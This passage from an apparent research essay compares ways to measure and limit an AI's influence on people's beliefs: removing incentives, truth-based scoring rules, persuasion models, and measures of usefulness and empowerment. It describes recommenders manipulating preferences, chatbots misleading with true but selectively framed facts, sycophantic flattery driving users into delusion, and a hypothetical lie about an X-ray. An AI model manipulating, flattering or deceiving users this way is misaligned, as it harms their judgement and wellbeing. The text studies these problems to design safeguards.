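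This shows that the penalty works as its designers intended, but not that the resulting tastes are better. The penalised recommender did well on the scores it was trained to maximise, and the designers had built the simulated users so that an ordinary recommender would manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues warned against a system that tried to stop people's preferences from changing, and hoped that combining several imperfect standards would reduce the effect of each one's faults.

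The "natural" shift also depends on what is in the catalogue. If nine out of ten films on a service are thrillers, a random recommender shows mostly thrillers and may well give people a taste for them, so whoever stocked the catalogue has helped decide what counts as natural. The equivalent of a random recommender is even less clear for a chatbot, which writes its own content. Choosing words at random would make it unreadable, and it could only choose opinions at random if it had a list of them. Carroll and other colleagues later studied what an AI should aim for when it can change the preferences by which people judge it.

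### Taking away the AI's stake

The long-term recommender changed people's tastes because the change helped it meet its objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing that incentive. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write down what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. They change the AI's objective so that it has no reason to encourage any belief, which avoids having to decide which beliefs it should encourage.

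Suppose a news app chooses an article to show a reader and earns a reward for every click. Its choice can bring in clicks by two routes:

choice of article → appeal of the article → clicks

choice of article → reader's political beliefs → clicks

The app has two articles. A careful report on a flood would get five clicks. An angry attack on a political party would get four, plus three more on later articles because it would make the reader angrier about politics. An ordinary recommender counts all seven clicks, so it shows the angry article.

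To prevent this, the designer first marks the reader's political beliefs as delicate. The next step is to choose a default action, such as showing a random article, and estimate what the reader would believe after that. The recommender then scores each real option as if the reader's beliefs would turn out as they would under the default, whichever article it shows:

score(a) = R(a, Z(ā))

Here *a* is the article being considered, ā is the default action, Z(ā) is what the reader would believe after the default, and R is the number of clicks. The angry article's score still includes its own four clicks but not the extra three, so the recommender shows the report on the flood. The designer also has to block indirect routes, such as when the article makes the reader visit more often and the extra visits change their politics.

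*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for the incentive that this removes. Suppose the AI could choose how its decision affects the reader's beliefs separately from the decision's other effects. The AI has the incentive if that choice would matter to its success. The ordinary recommender has it because anger brings clicks, but an AI with the new objective does not. The paper also connects this incentive to intention, saying that an AI intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it towards its goal.

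Removing an AI's incentive to change something is different from forbidding the change, as Farquhar and colleagues show with a robot that earns points for getting ice cream. A short path is worth 10 points, but a pedestrian is blocking it. A long path is worth only 1 point, because the ice cream melts before the robot gets there. An ordinary robot pushes the pedestrian into the river and takes the short path. To prevent this, the designer marks the pedestrian's position as delicate and has the robot score its options as if he will stay where he is. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. But if he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it can still respond to where he actually is.

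A chatbot with no incentive to change your politics could still notice that you have become a socialist and recommend books accordingly. A penalty for changing your beliefs might have discouraged it from giving you the honest answer that made you a socialist. Without the penalty, it can give that answer even if your beliefs change as a result, as long as it does not choose the answer in order to change them.

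Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision. It is still easier than deciding which beliefs are good. A Catholic and a communist could agree, without giving up their own views, that an AI should have no stake in anyone's religion or politics. People might find it harder to agree about evolution, which a creationist would call delicate and a biologist might not.

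The choice of default action, like the choice of baseline, needs a defence. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to use a trusted policy's behaviour as the default, if designers can simulate its effects. Otherwise, designers can use a rule of thumb for how beliefs usually develop, or assume that beliefs stay fixed. In most multi-step cases, designers cannot calculate the required scores from experiments alone, and need a simulation or extra assumptions about cause and effect.

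### Influence without a motive

An AI that gains nothing from changing your beliefs can still change them by accident. Suppose the angry article gets six clicks on its appeal alone. The new objective then ranks it above the flood report, and the reader still gets angrier. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content that most interests people also happens to radicalise them.

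Preferences drifted by accident in a simulated feed with ten types of user and ten types of article, because users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Removing the system's incentive to change preferences slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing how well the system predicted users' interests. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A system that predicted users well would keep showing them the same topics, and so strengthen the tastes they already had.

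The simulation by Carroll and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement was not rewarded for changing users' future tastes, yet it pulled users towards the same region as the long-term recommender did, though less strongly. A flatterer could similarly confirm people's mistakes just by agreeing with whatever they say.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that they meant their method only for things that withstand accidental influence. They compare these to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be like this because most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions. They add that designers can test for this stability but would struggle to prove it. Their argument seems weaker for someone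 who talks mostly to one chatbot, since few others are pushing that person in different directions.

A designer could combine the two strategies by removing the AI's stake and then penalising any remaining drift. This might catch the angry article, but the designer would again have to choose which beliefs to count and what to compare them with.

### Explaining without caring

Byrnes objects that an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing would be a poor teacher. He thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to discover important truths, especially about how to keep AI safe, and explain them to people. He expects an indifferent AI to be unhelpful or impossible to follow. He wants one like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for better ways to explain things.

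An AI tutor whose goal is for a pupil to understand fractions has to change the pupil's beliefs about fractions. If a designer marked those beliefs as delicate, the tutor would have no reason to try a second explanation when the first one failed. Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, so if a designer lets an AI have goals about people's beliefs, it can influence what they want as well.

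One commenter on his post suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, whatever they conclude. If someone understood a powerful argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to change the prejudice. A biology tutor built this way would get its reward when a pupil could accurately explain the evidence for evolution, whether or not the pupil accepted evolution. This seems to be the best reply, and it gives the creationist the explanation he asked for, one that doesn't try to make him believe.

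The AI can still influence the conclusion through its choice of which arguments to explain. People also disagree about what full understanding is. A biologist might say that nobody who really understood the evidence could reject evolution, in which case a test of understanding becomes a test of agreement. And Byrnes might answer that some prejudices will stop people from acting on a warning about AI.

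Another commenter would let an AI influence beliefs in certain permitted ways, mostly without considering the consequences. Suppose an AI company asks its AI to help write the rules for the AI's own behaviour. The AI could explain the relevant considerations but should not choose its explanations to get the rules it prefers. If it thinks the company is about to make a mistake, it should openly leave a note with its reasons rather than quietly frame the discussion to change the result. The commenter accepts that such an AI would sometimes be less useful, and shares Byrnes's worry that an AI with strong goals of its own could gradually weaken these limits.

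A third suggestion gives a way to check whether an AI has a stake. If it is manipulating people into wanting pink ponies, you can predict how every conversation will end without knowing anything about the other person, whereas the outcome of honest advice should depend on who that person is. This test works well for advice about careers or holidays, but it would wrongly flag a good arithmetic teacher, who brings every pupil to the same answer for 7 × 8 without manipulating them.

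Another commenter raised a different problem with the disagreeable nerd. Someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory also wants you to understand it, notices where you are confused and looks for a better way to explain it. He may not know he is wrong. Byrnes wants an AI that behaves like this only about things that are true, so its builders need a way to tell what is true.

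## Does truth give a neutral standard?

Byrnes's good teacher and the sincere conspiracy theorist use the same methods, but the teacher is right. A designer could build this difference into the score by counting a change in belief as a gain if it brings the person closer to the truth and as a loss if it takes them further away.

### Scoring a belief against the facts

Statisticians use formulas called scoring rules to grade a forecast once they know what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces them to meteorology, where researchers wanted a grade that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect her best score only by stating the probability she believes.

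Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she thinks rain is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she claims to be certain of rain, her expected score is 0.7, so she does better by exaggerating. Now suppose an AI is rewarded under the same rule for the accuracy of its users' beliefs. If it thought a mushroom was 70% likely to be poisonous, it would do best by making the user certain of it, whereas under a strictly proper rule it would do best by bringing the user to 70%.

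The logarithmic score is strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to the truth, so a change in belief earns

gain = ln(new probability of the truth / old probability of the truth)

In the mushroom example, the chatbot moved two people from 0.2 to 0.95 that their mushroom was poisonous. The results are now different:

- death cap: ln(0.95/0.2) ≈ +1.56
- chanterelle: ln(0.05/0.8) ≈ −2.77

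The loss is larger than the gain because the person with the chanterelle started out mostly right and ended up confidently wrong. The person the chatbot persuaded that a death cap was safe also loses 2.77.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that the logarithmic score is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging the gain and the loss using the person's new probabilities gives 0.95 × 1.56 − 0.05 × 2.77 ≈ 1.34, which is the size of the change. So the divergence is the improvement in score that someone would expect if their new belief were correct. Both mushroom hunters would expect the same improvement, even though only one hunter's score improved.

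There are many strictly proper rules, and they can rank the same people differently. Suppose Anna and Ben each examine ten death caps. Anna gives each one a probability of 0.6 of being poisonous. Ben gives nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.001. The Brier score, another strictly proper rule, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth, so lower is better. Ben does better on it, with 1.0 to Anna's 1.6. Anna does better on the logarithmic score, where higher is better, with −5.1 to Ben's −7.0, because it penalizes Ben's near-certain mistake far more heavily.

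Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data would not settle such disagreements between imperfect forecasters, so people have to choose a rule that suits their purpose. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because it can be interpreted directly in terms of probabilities and bits of information. A designer who accepts this reason, which is not a moral one, also accepts a view of how bad confident mistakes are.

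Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, built a score of this kind for chatbots. In one task, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer, played by another model, to view a house. The researchers list five true features of the house and estimate what the buyer believes about each one before and after the conversation. They then measure how much further from the truth the buyer has moved, which they call belief misalignment.

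Twenty people rated 60 of these and similar dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the amount the listener's beliefs changed in any direction and 0.61 for a count of false statements. Belief misalignment did only slightly better than the amount of change, perhaps because a salesman who changes your mind a lot has often misled you. The gap would probably be larger in a sample with more honest teachers.

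Abdulhai and colleagues also used the score as a penalty in training. On the house task, the model trained this way had a belief misalignment of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its task performance score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

### Misleading people with true statements

A designer could avoid measuring beliefs by requiring only that the AI say true things. Results from Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this would miss much of the AI's influence on beliefs. Of their four tasks, the one about persuading someone to give to charity had the lowest rate of false statements but the highest belief misalignment.

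Armstrong explained in 2019 why honesty might not be enough. He imagined an AI that is entirely on your side and wants to tell you something important. If it is much more intelligent than you, it has to simplify. It leaves out details that don't matter and some that arguably do, emphasises whatever helps you understand, and plays down what would only confuse you. A clever manipulator does the same things. It can mislead you while telling you only the truth, or even the whole truth if it chooses the order well.

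*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested something close to this on 12 configurations of language models, including GPT-5.4. Each of its 160 scenarios contains six facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three for it and three against it. The model summarises the facts twice, once as a neutral assistant and once as, for example, an employee of a company that wants more customers.

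Even with a goal to promote, the models included about 99% of the facts on both sides. But they tended to put the favourable facts earlier, and every model described the facts in terms that better suited its goal. For example, a model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the figure.

Giannouris and colleagues score the text, not the reader, so these results don't show how far anyone's beliefs would move. They also compare each model with its own neutral summary, and this comparison can't detect any slant already in that summary.

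Armstrong concluded that explanation seems to differ from manipulation only in leaving you with a better understanding. That favours scoring the person's beliefs over checking the AI's statements, but he noted that understanding is hard to measure. He also saw that rewarding an AI for producing it gives the AI a reason to aim at particular states of mind, which is the motive Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove. Scoring beliefs also ignores the means of persuasion, which are usually why people call something manipulation. A chatbot that convinced a man that vaccines are safe would score as well with a forged study as with a real one.

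One critic answered that teachers also aim at particular states of mind and seem able to measure understanding. Another said that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions of manipulation fail, and that a better one might exist. Armstrong saw no sharp boundary between explaining and manipulating, but thought designers could still forbid the extreme cases.

### The prosecutor and the judge

An example from economics shows a different weakness in scoring the person's final beliefs. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and draws the correct conclusion from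 the results.

The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, it clears him with probability 4/7 and points to guilt with probability 3/7. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Investigation clears him | Investigation points to guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 70 innocent | 40 | 30 |
| 30 guilty | 0 | 30 |

If the investigation points to guilt, the judge knows the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60, or one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the chances are even. With a slightly more accurate investigation, the prosecutor could make her strictly prefer to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows only 30 are guilty.

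The plan works because the judge convicts only when her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches one half. Without an investigation she would acquit everyone, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the evidence makes her more confident that someone is innocent. He can therefore leave her in doubt only in the cases where doubt helps him.

By the logarithmic score, the prosecutor's investigation improves the judge's beliefs on average. Before the investigation, she assigns the truth a probability of 0.3 if the defendant is guilty and 0.7 if he is innocent, so her expected score is 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.61. Afterwards, she is certain and correct in 40% of cases and assigns guilt a probability of one half in the other 60%, so her expected score is 0.6 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.42. This is a gain of about 0.19.

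Her verdicts are no more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent people. Now she is right about 40 innocent people and 30 guilty ones, which is also 70. She still makes 30 mistakes, but she now convicts innocent people instead of freeing guilty ones.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A rational listener who knows how someone selected the evidence cannot expect to lose accuracy by hearing it, so a score based on truth will never penalise the selection on average. A designer could instead compare the prosecutor with one who ran a complete investigation, which would have improved the judge's score by 0.61. By that standard, he withheld about two thirds of what she could have learned. The comparison is easy here because the only question is whether the defendant is guilty, but it is much harder for a chatbot that could tell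 its user about almost anything.

### Flattering a rational user

The judge at least becomes better informed on average, but a rational user of a flattering chatbot may become convinced of something false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this. It followed reports of people who came to believe outlandish things during long conversations with chatbots. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres, decided he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice.

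In the model, a user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, which is true. In each round she voices an opinion, usually the one she finds more likely, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot shows her one at random. A flattering chatbot shows her whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires. Each headline she sees multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she passes 99% certainty once one side is 12 headlines ahead.

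Suppose the chatbot never makes anything up, and the user has come to believe that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would show her a misleading headline 40% of the time, so the evidence would gradually correct her belief. A flattering chatbot can show her a misleading headline whenever at least one of the two headlines it has is misleading, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. She then sees more evidence for her mistake than against it, even though every headline is true.

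Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent evidence, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this much less common but did not prevent it. Even a chatbot that flattered in only one round out of ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite a measured flattery rate of 50% to 70% across several leading models.

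The user's reasoning is flawless, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues tested whether a warning would protect her by giving her a correct understanding of how the chatbot flatters and having her estimate how often it does so. She was misled less often, but still more often than by an impartial chatbot. Flattery with true statements now worked better than flattery with made-up ones, probably because it is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this user to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who also knows how she is being influenced.

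*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested a similar idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. If someone guesses "increases by 2", an AI can offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule and so teaches them nothing. With ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% of those who gave a final answer found the rule. When the AI showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% did. More people in the random group left before finishing, which might explain a little of the gap.

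Evidence from real conversations is more limited. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed over 390,000 messages involving 19 people and found patterns consistent with a feedback loop. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them lasted longer. The study can't show how often this happens to users in general. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) later used a mathematical model and found that evidence can bring a user back to the truth if it is strong and authentic enough.

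A score for the accuracy of the user's beliefs would register these failures even when the chatbot had said nothing false, which is an advantage over checking statements one at a time. If the user's confidence that vaccines are safe fell from 0.5 to 0.01, the score would change by ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9.

But the score covers only beliefs someone has thought to measure. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that flattery is dangerous, but criticises accounts that mostly look at how chatbots reinforce particular beliefs. A score could record that Torres was wrong about the universe without recording that he had stopped speaking to his family.

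### Which truths are worth telling?

An accuracy score needs weights for the same reason the penalty on size does. Without them, learning the code of the bicycle lock would earn about 9.2 and learning the warning about the death cap would earn 1.56, so the designer again has to decide which truths matter more.

Researchers who measure deception already make this kind of judgment. Abdulhai and colleagues track the features of a house that a buyer cares about. Giannouris and colleagues keep a fact only if it is "material", meaning it could plausibly affect the person's decision. The grading rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) allows a model to leave out "irrelevant details". It counts withholding information as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve "a materially false impression".

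These standards work well for houses. Almost everyone agrees that a buyer would want to know about the garage. They are harder to apply when a woman asks a chatbot for help deciding whether to have an abortion. An opponent of abortion may think she needs to know how far the foetus has developed. A supporter may see a description of this as an attempt to make her feel guilty. Both accept that the description is true, and it could affect her decision, but they disagree about whether an honest adviser would bring it up.

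One critic of Armstrong's argument objected that facts do not depend on what anyone values or wants, so there may be a neutral procedure for sharing truths. For example, a teacher could tell a student whichever truths the student would find most interesting or surprising. The critic also thought it more promising to define what counts as explaining than to list every improper way of influencing someone. Computer security engineers make a similar choice when they block everything except what they have approved.

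Armstrong's side of the debate replied that no mind can hold every truth, so what someone learns must be either random or guided by some goal. Suppose a student has an hour to learn about British rule in India. One teacher would spend it on the railways and another on the famines. Both would say only true things and make her beliefs more accurate, but she would probably form a very different opinion of the empire depending on which one taught her. Selecting facts at random would avoid the choice, but most of the hour would go on trivia, such as the number of bolts in a particular bridge.

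Choosing the most surprising facts is also a goal, and it favours whatever the student least expects, which depends on what earlier teachers chose to tell her. The critic suggested estimating how valuable each fact would be to the student, given her own beliefs and preferences, so that the teacher would not have to impose a goal of his own. But this measure depends on usefulness as well as truth, and the two can conflict, since true information sometimes leads people to make worse choices.

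### Questions without an agreed answer

To calculate a gain in accuracy, someone has to know what is true. Raising a person's probability that God exists from 0.1 to 0.9 scores ln(0.9/0.1), or about +2.20, if God exists and −2.20 if not. A Christian designer and an atheist designer could use the same formula and disagree only about the sign.

If a designer gives God's existence a probability of 0.5 and averages a person's score if God exists with their score if God doesn't, the AI would earn reward by making everyone agnostic. Neither a believer nor an atheist would call this neutral. It happens because a strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to the person whose probability matches the one used in the average. Under the logarithmic score, moving a believer from 0.9 to 0.5 would earn the AI 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, and moving an atheist from 0.1 to 0.5 would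 earn it the same.

The designer could instead leave such questions out and score only questions of fact. Armstrong distinguishes between "some sex can lead to pregnancy", which is a fact, and "sex before marriage is a sin", which he regards as a value. He thinks calling both truths causes confusion. Many Christians would say the second is also a fact, so even deciding what to leave out takes a position.

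Political arguments often include questions whose answers can be scored. Waghmare and Ziegel mention forecasting tournaments, in which people predict events and organisers score the predictions once the outcome is known. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage could agree to score predictions of next year's unemployment rate. They might still argue about how much of any rise in unemployment the new wage had caused, and no outcome would show whether the wage was fair.

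Even if the score covers only facts, the AI can still influence people's values. Armstrong observed, without offering data, that people who understand more about the world tend to become more individualist and to have less respect for traditional practices and group identities. He mostly welcomes these changes, but he recognises that they are changes in values and that people with different values could object to them. He noted that some religious groups already regard secular schooling as indoctrination.

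Suppose a girl in a strict religious community learns biology and history from an AI tutor, which tells her nothing false and never mentions her religion. By eighteen she knows far more, and she has stopped praying. A score that counts only the facts she has learned would leave out her no longer praying, the change that matters most to her parents and perhaps to her.

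## Can a change in belief be scored by what it lets the person achieve?

A designer could instead judge the girl's lessons by how much they help her do what she wants. If she hopes to become a nurse, learning biology would score highly. This score also gives a reason to weight some truths more heavily than others. The code of a bicycle lock is useful to the bicycle's owner and useless to a stranger in another city, though both would gain the same number of nats by learning it.

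### A robot in a shared kitchen

Klassen and colleagues built such a score for a simulated robot that shares a kitchen with a person. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, then the person comes in to fetch something. The robot can see everything, but the person cannot see inside closed cupboards and did not watch the robot at work.

When the robot finishes, it gets a bonus in proportion to how well the person can then expect to do. Its reward for the last step is

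α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × E[V(h, s)]

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward for that step, h is everything the person has observed, and s is the actual state of the kitchen. V(h, s) is the total reward the person will collect from then on. It depends on h because people choose their actions based on what they have seen, and on s because the results of those actions depend on the actual state. The robot does not know what the person wants, so E averages over the possibilities. The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the robot's own task against the person's success, and γ discounts later rewards. In the experiments α₁ and γ were 1 and α₂ was 4.01, so a point for the person counted about four times as much as a point for the robot.

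The formula has no term for belief. A false belief costs the robot something only if it leads the person to do worse.

Klassen and colleagues compared this robot with one that got no bonus and one whose bonus was calculated as if the person could see everything. Whoever takes an action loses one point. In the first three experiments, the robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, and has to put them away somewhere. The person expects to find each item where it was. The robot with no bonus puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot with the perfect-sight bonus puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, because a person who could see through the doors would need fewer steps to reach it there. The robot with the correct bonus puts each item back in its place, losing four extra points to do so.

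The table gives the points that the person loses because of the robot's behaviour:

| Experiment | Correct bonus | No bonus | Bonus assuming perfect sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person needs the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B: person needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | cannot finish | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | 0 | 8 | 8 |

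In experiment D, the floor is wet but the person can't see the water. A "Wet Floor" sign stands in the robot's way, and if the robot knocks it over, the person assumes the floor is dry, slips and loses 10 points. A measure of physical damage would record only the fallen sign. The robot with the correct bonus goes around the sign. It loses 2 points by taking the detour, but the accident would have reduced its bonus by about 40. The robot that assumes the person has perfect sight knocks the sign over. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version of the work, that a person who could see the water would not need a sign.

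In experiment E, the person only needs something from the fridge. If the robot leaves the right-hand cupboard open, the person notices the food inside, doesn't realise it has expired, and eats it. The penalty is 3 points for the detour and 5 for the illness. The robot with the correct bonus takes one extra step to close the cupboard. The belief that there was food in the cupboard would have been true, so an accuracy score would have counted it as a gain.

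Closing the door protects the person by keeping them ignorant. If the robot could speak, it could instead tell them that the food had expired, and they would again go straight to the fridge and lose nothing. The formula gives the robot the same bonus for hiding a danger as for explaining it, provided the person does equally well afterwards.

A robot could also raise its bonus by making the person better off, for example by moving the dishes closer to the door. For designers who only want to prevent harm, Klassen and colleagues describe a cap that gives the robot no credit for raising V above the person's starting level. Under that cap, a chatbot would lose reward for misleading someone but gain none for teaching them.

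These are early results in a toy world, and the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand.

### Useful lies and disputed facts

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot penalise false beliefs directly. In their pandemic example, Bob's assistant would score best by letting him keep believing the mall was closed. Similarly, a medical chatbot could frighten a smoker into quitting by inventing a shadow on his X-ray. If he wants a long life and the lie helps him get it, the formula would reward the lie.

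The designer could try to prevent this by adding "be told the truth" to the smoker's goals, but the method handles goals about knowledge badly because it does not represent what the person believes. Klassen and colleagues give the example of someone whose task is simply to learn where an object is. Many people who ask whether God exists likewise want to know the answer, whether or not it is useful.

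The formula also requires the actual state of the world, *s*. In the kitchen example, the robot has this information, since it can tell that the floor is wet. But suppose a woman wants to be saved after death, and a chatbot converts her to Christianity. A Christian designer would say this helped her enormously, while an atheist designer would say it did nothing for that goal. They disagree about *s*, so this approach has the same problem as scoring truth. If she wanted friends and somewhere to sing, both designers could agree that joining a church had helped, because they can observe whether she found them there.

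A change in belief that helps one person may hurt another. For example, learning that a family is on holiday helps a burglar rob them. Klassen and colleagues note that a realistic setting would contain many people with conflicting objectives, whereas their kitchen has only one person. The designer would have to decide whose goals count and how much. Nearly everyone would agree about the burglar, but people would disagree about an election, where an AI that helps one campaign find better arguments makes the other side less likely to win.

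### True information that leads to a worse choice

Scoring a change in belief by its usefulness can still reveal a kind of misleading that scoring it by accuracy misses. One reader of Armstrong's 2019 argument about explanation and manipulation gave an example with two options of uncertain value, which we can picture as slot machines. A woman thinks machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2. She is unsure of both figures, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. In fact, A pays 1/2 and B pays 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she plays B.

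An adviser now shows her a long and truthful record of B's results. Her estimate for B drops to about 2/3, which is correct. She still thinks A pays 1, so she switches to A and loses an average of 1/6 per play, even though her beliefs are now more accurate. The reader thought doing this deliberately should count as manipulation. An adviser who showed her both records would have kept her on B.

If she keeps playing, she will probably notice her mistake. Suppose each payout varies around the machine's average with a standard deviation of 1, and she has average luck on A. After *n* plays, a rational estimate of A's average is

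(1 + n/2) / (1 + n)

This is 0.75 after one play and 2/3 after two, when the machines tie. After three it is 0.625, so she goes back to B, having lost at most half a point in total. A lucky run could keep her on A for longer. Over a thousand plays the harm is tiny, but a person choosing an operation or a pension may get to choose only once, so the designer has to decide how far ahead to count.

The example is consistent with a well-known theorem about the value of information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that, under a broad range of conditions, rational agents should expect to do at least as well if they gather information before they act. The theorem has exceptions, for instance when the choice itself affects the facts the person is unsure about. The woman at the slot machines is not one of them, because the theorem is about what she should expect beforehand. By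 her own estimates, learning B's true average was worth about 0.08 per play, since she could switch to A if B turned out to pay less than 1. The adviser, who knew both machines, could expect her to lose 0.17.

The designer has to choose between these two expectations. If the score uses the woman's expectation, giving her free information can never count against the adviser, as long as she is rational and the theorem applies. If the score uses the adviser's expectation, it can register the harm, but what counts as helping her then depends on the adviser's beliefs about the facts. Relying on those beliefs is reasonable for slot machines, whose payouts anyone can check, but less reasonable when a chatbot with firm views on economics decides which true statistics would lead a voter to the wrong candidate.

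The same reader pointed out that some true news only makes a person sadder, and that sharing it does not seem like manipulation. If the designer counts a good mood among a person's goals, an AI would lose reward for telling a man that his brother had died, even though most people would want him to know.

### Measuring power without knowing the goals

A designer who doesn't know what someone wants could measure how many different things they are able to bring about. Researchers call this quantity empowerment. The standard formula is

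Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is what the person does and S′ is the situation that follows. I is the mutual information between them, which is how much you could learn about the situation by knowing what the person did. The maximum is over every way the person could choose their actions. If a woman is in a room with four doors, each leading to a different place, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, regardless of where she wants to go. Locking one door reduces it to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If all four doors lead to the same corridor, her empowerment is zero.

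This is why some people hope that an AI could help humans without first learning their values. Jacob Cannell proposed this approach in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Harms used a related measure, also called empowerment, in his formula for corrigibility.

Counting outcomes raises the same problem as counting atoms or beliefs, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as different. A man with twenty coins can arrange them as heads or tails in over a million ways, which gives him 20 bits. His choice of whether to have a heart operation adds only 1 bit. A designer could leave out the coins, but only by judging that they matter less than the operation.

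The formula also misses many changes in belief. If a chatbot falsely tells the woman that three of the doors are locked, she could still open all four, so her empowerment remains 2 bits. To register the lie, the designer has to count only what she could achieve given what she has seen and heard. One way is to list many goals and average how well she would do if she tried each:

Power(h, s) = (1/n) × Σ V_g(h, s)

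Here V_g is her success at goal *g*, and *n* is the number of goals. This measure combines the method of Klassen and colleagues with Turner's wide range of goals, but applies to the person's abilities, not the AI's. If each goal is to reach a different room, believing the lie lowers her power from 1 to 1/4, and telling her the truth restores it to 1.

This score can identify some harmful influence without judging what people should want. If a chatbot falsely tells an immigrant that the law forbids her to open a bank account, she becomes less able to rent a flat, start a business, or give money to a mosque or a socialist party. People with opposed politics and religions could agree that this has reduced her power. They would still need to choose which goals to count, but almost any reasonable list would give the same result.

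The score is much less informative about a religious conversion. A Methodist who becomes a Muslim can still do nearly everything he could do before, if he tries, so the score is close to zero. It would also be close to zero for a Muslim who becomes a Methodist, which makes it neutral between the two religions. But it is just as close to zero if a cult persuades a man to devote all his attention to it while leaving his money, health and knowledge intact.

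An AI could even control what someone does without reducing their measured power. Suppose it has persuaded the woman to always leave by the red door, and can predict that she will every time. The empowerment formula still gives her 2 bits, because it counts every door she could choose. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the better an AI can predict people, the less sense it makes to describe them as empowered. Their decisions, and even their deepest desires, have causes that the AI can influence.

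### When the goal itself changes

Imagine a young man who wants to be a concert pianist and has a 5% chance of becoming one. An AI persuades him that he would rather be a piano tuner. He stops preparing for the stage and now has a 90% chance of success in his new trade. If he had not changed his mind, he would never have trained as a tuner. The result depends on which goals the designer uses:

| What the designer measures | Without the AI | With the AI | Change |
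|---|---|---|---|
| Success at his original goal | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Success at his new goal | 0 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| Average success at both, if he tried each | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0 |

The table would be the same however the AI persuaded him, whether it played him recordings of his rivals and let him draw his own conclusion or humiliated him every day for a year.

If the designer scores the AI by the man's original goal, the AI will lose reward for nearly any change in that goal, including one he later considers the best of his life. If the designer uses the new goal, the AI can raise its score by persuading people to want things that are easy to get. The designer could let the man choose which goal to use, but his choice may depend on whether the designer asks him before or after the persuasion.

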